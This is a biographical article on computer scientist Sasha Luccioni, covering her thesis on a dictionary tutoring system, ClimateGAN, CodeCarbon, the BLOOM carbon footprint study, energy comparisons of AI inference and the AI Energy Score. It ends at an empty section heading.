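# Sasha Luccioni's career: from a doctorate in cognitive computing to measuring AI's environmental cost

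## Language science, a doctorate on tutoring software, and work in industry (to 2019)

Alexandra Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist in Montréal who measures the energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of artificial intelligence (AI). She finished a doctorate at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) in 2018, worked for the software company Nuance Communications (2017–2018) and the bank Morgan Stanley (2018–2019), and held a postdoctoral post at the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute (2019–2021). From 2021 to 2026 she worked at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, where her title was AI and climate lead (Goldman, 2026, *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*). She is now chief scientific officer of the Sustainable AI Group, which she co-founded. The group launched on 13 May 2026 and advises big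 businesses on using AI more sustainably (Hemmadi, 2026).

In AI, a model is a program that learns its behaviour from data rather than having it written by hand. Training is the computation that produces the model, and inference is the computation that runs each time someone uses it, for example to get an answer to a question. Both consume electricity, and generating electricity usually releases greenhouse gases. These gases differ in how strongly they warm the planet, so researchers convert them to CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect.

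### From linguistics to cognitive computing

According to her *CV*, Luccioni earned a bachelor's degree in language science from the Université Sorbonne Nouvelle in Paris in 2010 and a master's in cognitive science from the École normale supérieure, also in Paris, in 2012. The master's included a minor in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

Luccioni's doctorate was in *informatique cognitive*, translated as "cognitive informatics" on the English title page of her thesis and "cognitive computing" on her CV. On her current website she calls it a PhD in AI. The field combines cognitive science, which studies how people perceive, reason and learn, with computer science, which provides ways to represent those processes in software. Her thesis, *STI-DICO* (Luccioni, 2018), has a cognitive part, a study of what people do when they look something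 up in a dictionary, and a computing part, a program that teaches them to do it better.

Jacqueline Bourdeau was Luccioni's main supervisor, and Ophélie Tremblay and Roger Nkambou were the other two. In the preface, Luccioni credits Tremblay with persuading her that dictionaries were worth studying and Nkambou with proposing the type of software.

### A tutor for dictionary skills

An intelligent tutoring system is software that, like a human tutor, tries to follow a learner's work, diagnose the misunderstanding behind an error and adjust the lesson. STI-DICO takes its name from the French term, *système tutoriel intelligent*, and is for future teachers of French in Québec. The province's Ministry of Education expects pupils to learn to use a dictionary, but Luccioni, Nkambou and colleagues pointed out in a 2016 conference paper, *STI-DICO*, that primary school teachers had not been trained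 to teach this. Early results from Tremblay's survey of 300 Québec teachers suggested that they considered themselves qualified but mostly knew the basic uses, such as looking up definitions and synonyms. Luccioni chose to teach teachers because each could pass the skill on to many classes of pupils.

She used design-based research, a method in education research that proceeds in rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one.

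The first of her four rounds consisted of a review of more than 500 publications and informal talks with three specialists. Luccioni concluded that earlier studies had described the steps people take in a dictionary and the errors they make, but had neglected the knowledge behind them. Many also relied on questionnaires, in which people tend to report what they think they do. In March 2015 a jury gave her research proposal an A but told her to drop its final stage, which it judged too time-consuming. That stage was a long-term test of whether teachers who had used the system passed their knowledge on to students. The advice was sensible for a doctorate, but no other part of the plan would have measured an effect in classrooms.

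In the second round Luccioni listed what a competent dictionary user knows. In the thesis she calls the list a "cognitive model", though it is not a model in the AI sense. She compiled it by hand from dictionary research, the ministry's curricula and an existing catalogue of over 200 linguistic concepts. The version she sent out for review had 25 concepts and 125 skills, on four levels of difficulty. For metaphor, a learner should be able to define the concept, then recognise a metaphorical use of a word, then use one in a sentence, and finally find the metaphorical sense in a dictionary entry.

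A theoretical linguist, a specialist in vocabulary teaching and a specialist in how people learn to write rated the inventory on five-point scales. Their average rating was 4.33 for the statement that the 25 concepts were necessary and sufficient, and 3.33 for the statement that the skills were specified in a clear and relevant way. Luccioni acted on 57 of their 64 comments. The most consequential came from the vocabulary specialist, who found it counter-intuitive to arrange dictionary skills under linguistic concepts and asked why Luccioni had not started from the steps of consulting a dictionary. Luccioni rebuilt the inventory around seven everyday tasks. Support for the skills themselves is weaker than the averages suggest, because the vocabulary specialist, whom Luccioni had asked to check them, rated very few individually.

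### Six people thinking aloud

The reorganised inventory now contained a claim about behaviour, namely that particular tasks call on particular skills, and the third round tested it. In a think-aloud experiment, participants say everything that passes through their minds as they work. Luccioni recruited six people aged 18 to 45 and sorted them into two beginners, two intermediates and two experts. All used Antidote, an electronic French dictionary, and played the part of a primary school teacher. They had to:

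- find the right sense of a word with several meanings;
- find the meaning of an unknown expression;
- find the meaning of an idiom;
- replace a repeated word with synonyms;
- replace colloquial words with more suitable ones;
- build a bank of words around a theme;
- identify and correct errors.

Researchers ticked off concepts and skills on a grid during each session, then coded the recordings a second time and kept what most of them agreed on.

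| Group average | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes:seconds) | 9:54 | 17:17 | 21:43 |
| Total steps | 32.0 | 32.6 | 40.5 |
| Steps that found the information sought | 94.4% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| Linguistic concepts named per task | 2.59 | 3.88 | 4.16 |
| Skills used per task | 4.57 | 5.52 | 7.62 |

The experts took more than twice as long as the beginners. Luccioni argues that this is because beginners stop at the first usable answer, while experts know the dictionary holds more and keep looking. She calls the experts' habit "enriched" use, but acknowledges that she could not measure how rich anyone's information was.

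Beginners were slower than experts on only one task, which involved the idiom *peur bleue* (literally "blue fear", a bad fright). Antidote has no separate entry for the idiom and defines it under *bleu*. Experts took 1:05 on average and beginners 1:54, and at least one participant never found the definition. Luccioni interprets the beginners' longer times here as a sign that they lack skill, but interprets their shorter times on the other six tasks the same way. Each interpretation is plausible for its own task, but a hypothesis that fits both outcomes gets little support from either. With two people in each group, one slow or talkative person could also shift an average considerably. Luccioni had also used knowledge of linguistics as one criterion for sorting participants into groups, so it is not very surprising that the experts named more linguistic concepts.

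Everyone, including the experts, named fewer concepts than the inventory predicted, and this result troubled Luccioni most. Either people can consult a dictionary well without those concepts, or they were using them without saying so. She leans towards the second explanation, reasoning that doing a hard task while talking leaves little attention to spare, but admits that her data cannot settle the question. This matters for the project because, if the first explanation is right, much of what STI-DICO teaches is not needed to consult a dictionary well.

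### The prototype and its trial

The fourth round turned the inventory into software, with modules on reading, planning, improving and correcting a text. In a typical exercise described by Luccioni and colleagues, the trainee is told only to improve a pupil's text that repeats the same word several times. The trainee has to notice the repetition, find the dictionary's section on synonyms and choose replacements.

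The tutoring runs in two loops, the inner of which responds to each step within an exercise. One question asks what *avaler* (to swallow) means in a sentence that uses it figuratively. A trainee who picks the literal sense gets a message explaining that the sentence calls for a figurative one, and a trainee who picks the wrong figurative sense gets a different message. A button offers three hints. The first sends the trainee back to the sentence, the second points out that the meaning is figurative, and the third gives the meaning itself, so the trainee only has to match it to an option. Luccioni prepared these replies for each question, using mistakes from the think-aloud experiment to predict where trainees would go wrong.

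The outer loop selects the next exercise by finding the one that requires the most skills the trainee has yet to master. Each exercise is labelled with the skills it requires, and a bar on the screen shows the trainee's progress in each skill. The bar shrinks after a wrong answer, and asking for hints reduces the credit for a right one.

Three trainee teachers at UQAM tried the prototype for up to an hour each, and two of them completed everything it offered. It did not crash. In about 81% of cases it recognised the answer and gave a specific reply; otherwise it gave a generic one. The outer loop varied the order of exercises from trainee to trainee, as designed. Error rates ranged from zero in an exercise on antonyms to 61% in one on collocations (habitual word combinations, such as "strong tea"), while each trainee's overall rate was between roughly 10% and 15%. All three trainees asked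 for hints, but only in roughly 4.5% to 7.5% of the cases where hints were available. Nobody requested a hint in nine of the 16 activities, and Luccioni saw trainees try several wrong answers in a row without asking for one.

All this is evidence that the software worked, but the trial could not show whether the trainees became better at using a dictionary, because it did not test their skills before and after. Luccioni acknowledges this and proposes a larger trial with both tests.

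In her closing chapter, she acknowledges other limits. The inventory covers one type of dictionary and one school system. Teachers may lack the time or the dictionaries to pass on what they learn. The exercises accept only a restricted range of answers, which suits a subject like language poorly. The 2016 paper had described trainees searching a working dictionary inside the program, but the finished prototype used screenshots of Antidote instead. She also regrets spending months on an authoring toolkit that she later abandoned.

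### Nuance and Morgan Stanley

Luccioni ends her thesis hoping to build adaptive tutoring into online courses with tens of thousands of students, perhaps as a postdoctoral project. By January 2018, the date on its title page, she already had a job in industry. People had written STI-DICO's responses by hand, and she mentions machine learning, which builds models from data, as a future way to estimate what a learner knows. In industry she worked with such models daily. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Sasha Luccioni*, a biography from her postdoctoral years, she spent two years applying deep learning (models with many successive layers of calculation) and natural language processing to industrial uses.

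At Nuance, Luccioni was on the core research team. She lists her work there as developing algorithms and statistical techniques for question answering and for dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with users. This work relates directly to her doctorate, in which she had wanted STI-DICO to analyse sentences that trainees wrote freely. One reason she gave for leaving this out was that it required more expertise in natural language processing than the project had.

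Morgan Stanley hired her in 2018 as a research scientist in its centre for AI and machine learning, where she took projects from development to deployment for several divisions of the bank. Much of the work concerned explainable AI, methods that let people see why a model produced a given output, and "human-in-the-loop" decisions, in which a person stays part of the process. She presented results from this work at NeurIPS 2019, a major machine-learning conference.

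By then she had left the bank for academia, a move covered in an article of 28 February 2019 listed on her CV. Accounts of her reasons differ. In NPR's *How tech companies could shrink AI's climate footprint*, from May 2025, she recalls growing climate anxiety and a "profound disconnect between my job and my values". Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*, from May 2026, gives a narrower motive, concern about how to explain and justify AI's own greenhouse gas emissions and water consumption. NPR's account deserves more weight because it quotes Luccioni directly, while Trellis paraphrases her. In the NPR quotes, she describes distress about the climate and about a job that did nothing for it, but does not mention AI's footprint. The dates are consistent with her having left over the climate more broadly, though they do not prove it. The earliest paper on AI's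 emissions among the selected publications on her CV comes from a workshop at the same NeurIPS 2019, after she had moved to Mila to work on uses of AI against climate change.

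## Research on AI and climate at Mila, 2019 to 2021

After leaving Morgan Stanley, Luccioni became a postdoctoral researcher in 2019 at Mila, a non-profit research institute in Montréal that specialises in deep learning. Her supervisor was Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Mila had more than 700 researchers by late 2020, according to its *Top AI Experts Create CodeCarbon* (2020).

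Her main project was This Climate Does Not Exist, a website that Bengio had envisioned. Her CV also lists work to bring fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics into Mila's training programmes. In 2019–2020 she taught a graduate course at UQAM on intelligent tutoring systems, the subject of her doctorate.

### Painting floods onto street photographs

People tend to think of climate change as something that happens later and elsewhere. Psychologists call this distancing, and some research suggests that realistic images of the effects can reduce it. The team wanted visitors to type in an address they cared about, such as a childhood home, and see it under water. Tousignant describes the goal as triggering empathy and prompting people to act in *This Climate Does Not Exist*, Mila's own account of the project.

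The images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues invented in Montréal in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator makes images. The discriminator receives a mix of these images and real photographs and estimates which are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, so the generated images gradually come to look like photographs.

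Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues (2019) presented the first prototype that May in *Visualizing the Consequences of Climate Change Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. They lacked data because hardly anyone has photographed the same house from the same spot before and during a flood. They therefore used CycleGAN, which needs only separate collections of dry and flooded scenes. It learns to convert each kind of scene into the other, and training penalises it when an image that goes through both conversions does not return to its original state. This suits floods poorly because grass, roads and dirt all turn into the same water, so the team collected only images of houses surrounded by lawns, more than 500 of them dry and as many flooded. They considered about 70% of 80 test images successful.

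Two years later, *ClimateGAN* (Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues, 2021) described the final version, which split the task between two models. The Masker predicts which parts of a photograph would be under water, and the Painter fills them in.

To train the Masker, the team built a virtual world of 1.5 square kilometres in a game engine and flooded it to a depth of about one metre. This gave them roughly 20,000 images in which they knew exactly where the water went, how far away everything was and what each object was. They added 5,540 real photographs of dry scenes, for which they lacked this information. A discriminator compared the Masker's outputs on real and simulated scenes, and training made the two harder to tell apart, so that what the Masker had learned in the virtual world would carry over to real streets. The Painter learned from 1,200 photographs of real floods to produce water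 that reflects the sky and nearby buildings. Finally, the program copies everything outside the mask from the original photograph.

The team had no real "after" pictures to compare against, so they evaluated the two parts in different ways. For the Masker, they labelled 180 Street View images by hand. Anything lower than half a metre had to be flooded, anything above 1.5 metres could not be, and the rest could go either way. They trained 18 versions of the Masker and found that five of their six proposed techniques reduced its error rate. For the finished pictures, they showed online workers two flooded versions of the same street, one by ClimateGAN and the other by one of five alternative methods, and asked which looked more like an actual flood. The workers preferred ClimateGAN to each alternative by a significant margin. This is good evidence that ClimateGAN was the most realistic of the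 six methods, but the comparison did not measure how many of its pictures would pass for photographs.

The project also became less of a forecast. In 2019 the team planned to base each image on flood projections for 2050 and to add controls that would show the effect of choices such as a carbon tax. But the ClimateGAN system takes only a photograph as input and adds an extreme flood to it, regardless of the actual risk at that address. It cannot vary the water level because the team lacked suitable data on the heights of objects in street scenes. The team chose the website's name partly to stress that the images are not real.

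The site also simulates wildfires and smog. CNN featured it on 14 October 2021 (Sandusky, 2021, *This website helps you imagine what extreme climate change will do*). Mila named Luccioni, Victor Schmidt and Alex Hernandez-Garcia as lead researchers in its press release, *Imagine the Climate Future in your Neighbourhood*. It is unclear whether the site changes what people do. Tousignant reports that most people who tried a pilot version expressed empathy, and quotes one who felt motivated to act, but gives no figures. People's feelings just after a visit are also weak evidence of what they will do later.

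### A survey of what machine learning could do

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in June 2019, surveys ways to use machine learning to cut emissions or adapt to a warmer climate. David Rolnick, then at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work, and Luccioni and Bengio were among the 22 authors. The survey covers 13 areas, from electricity and transport to education and finance. In electricity, for example, better forecasts of supply and demand would let grid operators keep fewer polluting plants on standby.

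Rolnick and colleagues label some uses "high leverage", some "long-term" (having their main effect after 2040) and some as having an uncertain impact. The impact of self-driving cars is uncertain because each trip might use less fuel, but people might drive so much more that total emissions rise. They acknowledge that these labels are partly subjective. They also warn that machine learning is no "silver bullet", since society has largely failed to adopt climate technologies that have existed for years.

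Luccioni wrote the sections on education and finance. In the education section, she returns to the subject of her thesis, and in its acknowledgements she thanks Jacqueline Bourdeau, her former supervisor. She describes how tutoring systems were moving from hand-written rules to methods that learn from data, and she labels AI in education long-term. She is more optimistic about the near future in the finance section, where she gives a "high leverage" label to predicting which investments climate change will damage, such as timber companies that wildfires could bankrupt.

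The survey's companion website belongs to Climate Change AI, an organisation that promotes machine-learning research on climate change and runs workshops at major AI conferences. Later biographies call Luccioni a founding member, but she lists herself only as a member on her CV.

### From AI as a help to AI as a source of emissions

Booth (2024), in *TIME*'s *Sasha Luccioni*, writes that Luccioni was researching how AI could help with climate change when she began to wonder whether AI was part of the problem. If so, she began to wonder about this after moving to Mila. She remained interested in how AI could help, and was still working on the flood website two years later.

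In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, published in June 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had already estimated the emissions from training several language models. They ran each model for up to a day while recording the processors' power draw, then multiplied the average draw by the training time the model's developers had reported. They added 58% for cooling and other overheads at a typical data centre and converted the result to emissions using the US average per unit of electricity.

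"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP", a 2019 paper, estimated that training BERT, a language model from Google, emitted about 650 kg of CO2-equivalent, and compared this to a flight across the United States. Its highest estimate, about 284 tonnes, was for an automated search through many possible model designs. That is nearly five times the paper's figure for an average car's lifetime emissions, including fuel.

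The figure for the search is also the least reliable, because the developers had used Google's specialised chips, whose power draw was not public. Strubell and colleagues therefore calculated what the search would have consumed on a different kind of chip. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, later reported in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that estimates of emissions that papers had left out had been off by factors of 100 to 100,000. They recommended that researchers publish their own emissions figures.

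Luccioni and her collaborators had been trying to make that easier since October 2019, when they introduced an online calculator in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019). Luccioni, Schmidt and Alexandre Lacoste of the company Element AI contributed equally to the paper, and Thomas Dandres of Polytechnique Montréal was the fourth author. The four credited Strubell and colleagues with drawing attention to the issue, but noted that the largest models were not necessarily typical of what researchers train.

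Users enter the type of chip, the hours of training and the location of the data centre. The central calculation is:

emissions = hardware power × hours × carbon intensity

Power times hours gives the energy used, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kWh is what a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour. Carbon intensity is the CO2-equivalent emitted per kWh of electricity. It is low for hydroelectricity and high for coal.

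Suppose that someone trains a model for two weeks (336 hours) on eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, each drawing 250 watts. Together they draw 2 kilowatts and use 672 kWh. With the carbon intensities that Lacoste and colleagues listed for three of Google's data centres, the same job gives very different results:

| Data centre | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions (kg) |
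|---|---|---|
| Montréal | 20 | 13 |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa | 566 | 381 |
| Mumbai | 920 | 618 |

Montréal runs on hydroelectricity and Mumbai's grid relies heavily on coal, so moving the job from Mumbai to Montréal would cut its emissions by about 98% without any change to the model. Strubell and colleagues had used a single national average, which hides this difference.

The saving would shrink if everyone did the same. Lacoste and colleagues point out that data centres on clean grids would fill up and other jobs would have to run elsewhere. Some researchers also cannot move their data, for example because of medical privacy. The estimate is rough, since it uses the chip's rated power rather than a measurement, and the paper's list of variables does not include cooling. It covers only training, although Lacoste and colleagues warned that inference could use a lot of energy when a model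 runs continuously at a large scale.

The calculator also shows how much of the estimated emissions the cloud provider has offset, for example by funding renewable energy. Its website, ML CO2 Impact, generates a paragraph that researchers can paste into their papers. The calculator still exists, but Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt state in *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact* that they no longer actively update its data or code.

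### CodeCarbon

The calculator relies on what users type in, while CodeCarbon, free software that Luccioni helped create, takes readings as a program runs. Mila released CodeCarbon on 1 December 2020 with BCG GAMMA (the data science arm of Boston Consulting Group), Haverford College and the software company Comet.ml. Schmidt co-founded the project, according to the podcast Talk Python. *Haverford Researchers Help Develop CodeCarbon To Address Computing Emissions* lists the professors Sorelle Friedler and Jonathan Wilson as team members. Booth reported in 2024 that developers had downloaded CodeCarbon more than a million times.

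Programmers add CodeCarbon to a program to estimate its carbon emissions. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the current version checks every 15 seconds how much power the main processor, GPUs and memory are drawing. It multiplies each reading by the length of the interval, adds up the results to get the energy used, and multiplies the total by the carbon intensity of the local grid.

CodeCarbon's accuracy depends on the machine. Many processors have built-in energy counters, but CodeCarbon often cannot access them, so it estimates power from how busy the processor is. On the machines the developers tested, these estimates ranged from about 60% too low to 190% too high, according to CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If CodeCarbon cannot read a GPU's power, it leaves the GPU out of the total, even though GPUs usually do most of the computation in training.

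Carbon intensity can be an even larger source of error. When CodeCarbon cannot determine where a machine is, it assumes a world average of 475 grams per kWh. Its own figure for Vermont is 24 grams, so the result for a computer there would be about 20 times too high, and the output file would not show that CodeCarbon had used the world average.

CodeCarbon leaves out cooling unless the user supplies a figure for it. It does not separately count data storage or network traffic, and it excludes embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware. It works only on hardware that the user controls, so people using a company's chatbot cannot measure the company's servers with it and still depend on what the company discloses.

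### Misinformation and the contents of the web

In 2021 Luccioni also worked part-time for UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data innovation lab. She developed a dashboard to help World Health Organization field staff track misinformation during the pandemic, and methods for searching and analysing material from radio stations around the world.

The same year, she studied Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers often use to train language models. Its version from late 2020 contained 2.6 billion pages. For *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of that version's files, filtered the pages by language, and analysed the remaining 5,835,339.

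Luccioni and Viviano looked for hate speech in three ways. A neural network flagged 5.24% of the pages, a simpler statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful terms flagged 6.38% when a page had to contain at least three of them. With a threshold of one term, the list flagged 17.78%. The first three totals are similar, but the methods often flagged different pages. The classifier, for instance, also picked up debates about racial supremacy. For sexually explicit content, a list of terms flagged 2.36% of pages with a threshold of one term and 1.36% with a threshold of three. These figures are best read as rough indications, because the researchers examined only samples of the flagged pages by hand.

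Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common filter. Some developers score web pages by how closely the text resembles Wikipedia and treat a high score as a sign of quality. The researchers divided their pages into thirds by this score. Pages with three or more sexual terms made up 3.11% of the lowest third and 0.42% of the highest. The neural network flagged hate speech in 5.66% of the lowest third and 5.77% of the highest, so the filter did not help on this measure. They argued that developers cannot be accountable for their language models without being open about the training text. Outsiders could hardly check it, because analysing all of Common Crawl would take far more computing power than most research institutions have.

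## Measuring AI's energy use at Hugging Face, 2021 to 2026

Luccioni joined Hugging Face in 2021 as a research scientist. She was AI and climate lead by 3 June 2024, when TWIML AI's *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni* (2024) introduced her by that title, though exactly when she took the title is unclear.

Hugging Face's website, the Hub, suits Luccioni's research because it hosts open models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Researchers can run these models on their own hardware, give them the same inputs and record how much electricity each one uses. The Hub also counts downloads, which gives some idea of which models people use.

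### The carbon footprint of BLOOM

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers, trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023), Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier of the chip company Graphcore, and Anne-Laure Ligozat of the French computer science laboratory LISN set out to count more than the electricity used in training.

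They started with the same formula as the online calculator from Luccioni's time at Mila. Training took 1,082,990 GPU hours, and each GPU was rated at 400 watts, which gives 433,196 kWh. The French grid emitted about 57 grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh, so running the GPUs accounted for 24.7 tonnes.

Because they had access to Jean Zay, they could also measure the power used by the rest of the system. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on without running anything added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109. Nearly half of the power therefore went to keeping the system ready. They estimated this idle consumption at 256,646 kWh over the whole training run.

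For the last part, embodied emissions, they assumed 2,500 kg for each server and 150 kg for each GPU, spread these over six years of use, and assigned BLOOM its share. Nvidia, which made the GPUs, did not publish a figure, so the 150 kg is an outside estimate of the minimum.

| Source of emissions | CO2-equivalent (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Running the GPUs (433,196 kWh × 57 g) | 24.7 |
| Idle consumption (256,646 kWh × 57 g) | 14.6 |
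| Making the servers and GPUs | 11.2 |
| Total | 50.5 |

The emissions total is probably somewhat too high. The two electricity figures together imply an average draw of about 243 kilowatts over the 118 days of training, but the measured total draw was 200. The difference is probably because a GPU's rated power already includes some of what it draws when idle. At 200 kilowatts, electricity would account for about 32 tonnes instead of 39, and the emissions total would be about 44.

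The computer's location affected emissions more than any of these factors. Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size, used less electricity in training than BLOOM (324,000 kWh) but emitted more (70 tonnes), because its grid emitted 231 grams per kWh. An outside estimate in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) put BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, mainly because it assumed a different location and electricity mix. Estimates could be just as far off for models whose developers do not disclose the training location.

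Training the final model accounted for only 37% of the emissions from the electricity BigScience used for computation. Most of the rest came from training smaller models during the project.

Luccioni and her co-authors then measured the energy used for inference. They ran BLOOM on a Google Cloud server for about 18 days, during which it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours (Wh) per request. Roughly three quarters of this energy went to keeping the model in memory. A busier server would have spread that energy over more requests, so the 4 Wh figure reflects the server's light traffic as much as BLOOM itself.

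### Comparing 88 models

Luccioni's next study, *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), dealt only with inference. She, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell ran 88 models on ten tasks. Jernite, a colleague at Hugging Face, also co-wrote her study of bias in image generators. Strubell, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, had led the 2019 study of training emissions.

For each task they selected eight of the most downloaded suitable models on the Hub and three popular datasets. Each model processed 1,000 inputs from each dataset, and they repeated every run ten times. All the models ran on the same type of GPU in an Amazon data centre in Oregon, and CodeCarbon recorded the energy.

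| Task | Mean energy per 1,000 inferences (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Sorting text into categories | 0.002 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a text | 0.003 |
| Sorting images into categories | 0.007 |
| Generating text | 0.047 |
| Summarising text | 0.049 |
| Captioning images | 0.063 |
| Generating images | 2.907 |

The kind of task explained more of the variation in energy use than the size of the model. A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative only chooses between two options, while a model that writes text chooses each word or part of a word from its whole vocabulary, and an image generator produces every pixel.

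The popular claim that generating one image uses as much energy as charging a phone comes from an early version of the paper. That version used a US Environmental Protection Agency figure of 0.012 kWh per charge, which the agency has since replaced with 0.022 kWh. The later version therefore gives an estimate of about half a charge, which applies only to the least efficient image generator in the study, at 11.49 kWh per 1,000 images. The median was 1.35 kWh per 1,000 images, or about 6% of a charge per image.

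Luccioni and her co-authors considered their most important finding to be that general-purpose models, which can do many tasks on request, produced more emissions than models built for a single task. They gave eight general-purpose models the same work as single-task ones. For judging whether a text was positive or negative, a small single-task model emitted 0.32 grams per 1,000 queries, while the general-purpose BLOOMz-7B, a relative of BLOOM, emitted 4.67 grams, about 15 times as much. On one set of science questions, the difference was about 33-fold.

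Part of this gap exists because many of the general-purpose models were much larger. The gap between a specialised question-answering model and the two smallest general-purpose ones was only a little over threefold. The general-purpose models were also more accurate on average at classifying text. The study is good evidence that using a general-purpose model is wasteful when a small one does the job well enough, but someone still has to check that the small one is good enough.

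The paper's energy figures are safer to quote than its emissions figures. It gives a carbon intensity of 297.6 grams per kWh for Oregon, but dividing the emissions listed for the general-purpose models by their listed energy use gives about 140. The discrepancy does not affect comparisons between models, because all of them ran in the same place.

Luccioni and her co-authors also calculated how many queries a model would have to answer before inference used as much energy as training. BLOOMz-7B took 59,257 kWh to train and fine-tune (adapt with further training) and used 0.0001 kWh per query, so inference would match training after about 593 million queries. A service with ten million queries a day would reach that number in two months.

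The results are less useful for estimating how much energy a chatbot uses. The models handled one input at a time, whereas commercial services handle many at once, which takes less energy per answer. But the text-generation test produced only ten tokens (words or parts of words) per input, and chatbots usually write far more.

### Bias in image generators

At Hugging Face, Luccioni also studied social bias in AI models. She wrote *Stable Bias* (2023) with Jernite, Christopher Akiki and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company. Mitchell had led the 2019 paper that proposed model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses and limits.

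A person in a generated image has no gender or ethnicity, so the researchers avoided assigning either. They generated some portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and others from prompts that named only a profession. They then compared the portraits for each profession with the identity portraits to find which they most resembled. In all three systems, DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, the results followed US employment patterns to some extent but under-represented marginalised groups. Later tests of image generators, including *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), cite the study.

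DALL-E 2 was a closed model, but it could still be studied for bias because the evidence was in the images it generated. Those images do not show how much energy was used to make them.

### The AI Energy Score

In February 2025 Luccioni and her collaborators launched the AI Energy Score, which rates models much as energy labels rate household appliances. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025), the US government's Energy Star label inspired the project, and the partners included Cohere, Meta, Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) reports that the launch version covered 166 models and ten tasks.

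Each model processes 1,000 inputs per task, drawn equally from three datasets, on Nvidia H100 GPUs. CodeCarbon records the energy used, and the rating counts only the GPUs' share. According to the AI Energy Score documentation, the organisers divide the range between the lowest and highest energy use for a task into five equal bands. Models in the lowest band get five stars and those in the highest get one. For text generation, the organisers first split the models into three classes by size. They plan to recalculate the stars about every six months, so a model can lose stars without using any more energy.

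A weakness of this method is that one very power-hungry model can stretch the scale. For finding answers in a text, the highest figure is 178 Wh per 1,000 queries, so a model that uses 34 Wh gets the same five stars as one that uses 0.06 Wh, less than a five-hundredth as much. The watt-hours are more informative than the stars. For example, they show that the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's open transcription model, uses more than six times as much energy as the smallest.

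In December 2025 the project added results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bloomberg Law's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that these models used 100 times more power on average than models without reasoning or with it switched off. The increase varied widely between models. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, reasoning raised the energy use of Qwen3-0.6B from 12 to 547 Wh per 1,000 queries, a factor of about 46, and that of SmolLM3-3B from 18 to 12,791 Wh, a factor of nearly 700.

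### Closed models

The companies that make the most popular chatbots keep their models closed, so Luccioni could not test them. Companies can run the AI Energy Score test themselves and submit the logs, but they are not required to. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of open models, she could measure them on her own GPUs, as Hugging Face reported, but the results revealed little about the models behind ChatGPT. Her new firm estimates the energy use of closed models from open ones that perform similarly, according to the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*.

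Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Misinformation by Omission* that, among 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025, direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. They also looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the text passing through its 20 most popular models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of people who use chatbots, but the developers of the most popular chatbots are no more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed none of the key information on their models' environmental impact.

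Luccioni and her co-authors argue that weak estimates fill the gap. They traced the common claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. A researcher then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for a search, 0.3 Wh, by ten. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search.

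They also looked at the claim that training a model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. The claim comes from Strubell's 2019 study, which estimated the emissions of an automated design search. Most training runs emit far less, but some now emit much more. Meta reported emissions of 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times the "five cars" figure.

Misinformation can also exaggerate AI's benefits. The claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% goes back to a 2021 Boston Consulting Group report, which included no detailed calculation.

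The paper recommends that developers publish energy figures in model cards and calculate emissions from the local grid without subtracting renewable energy certificates they have bought.

### What one prompt uses

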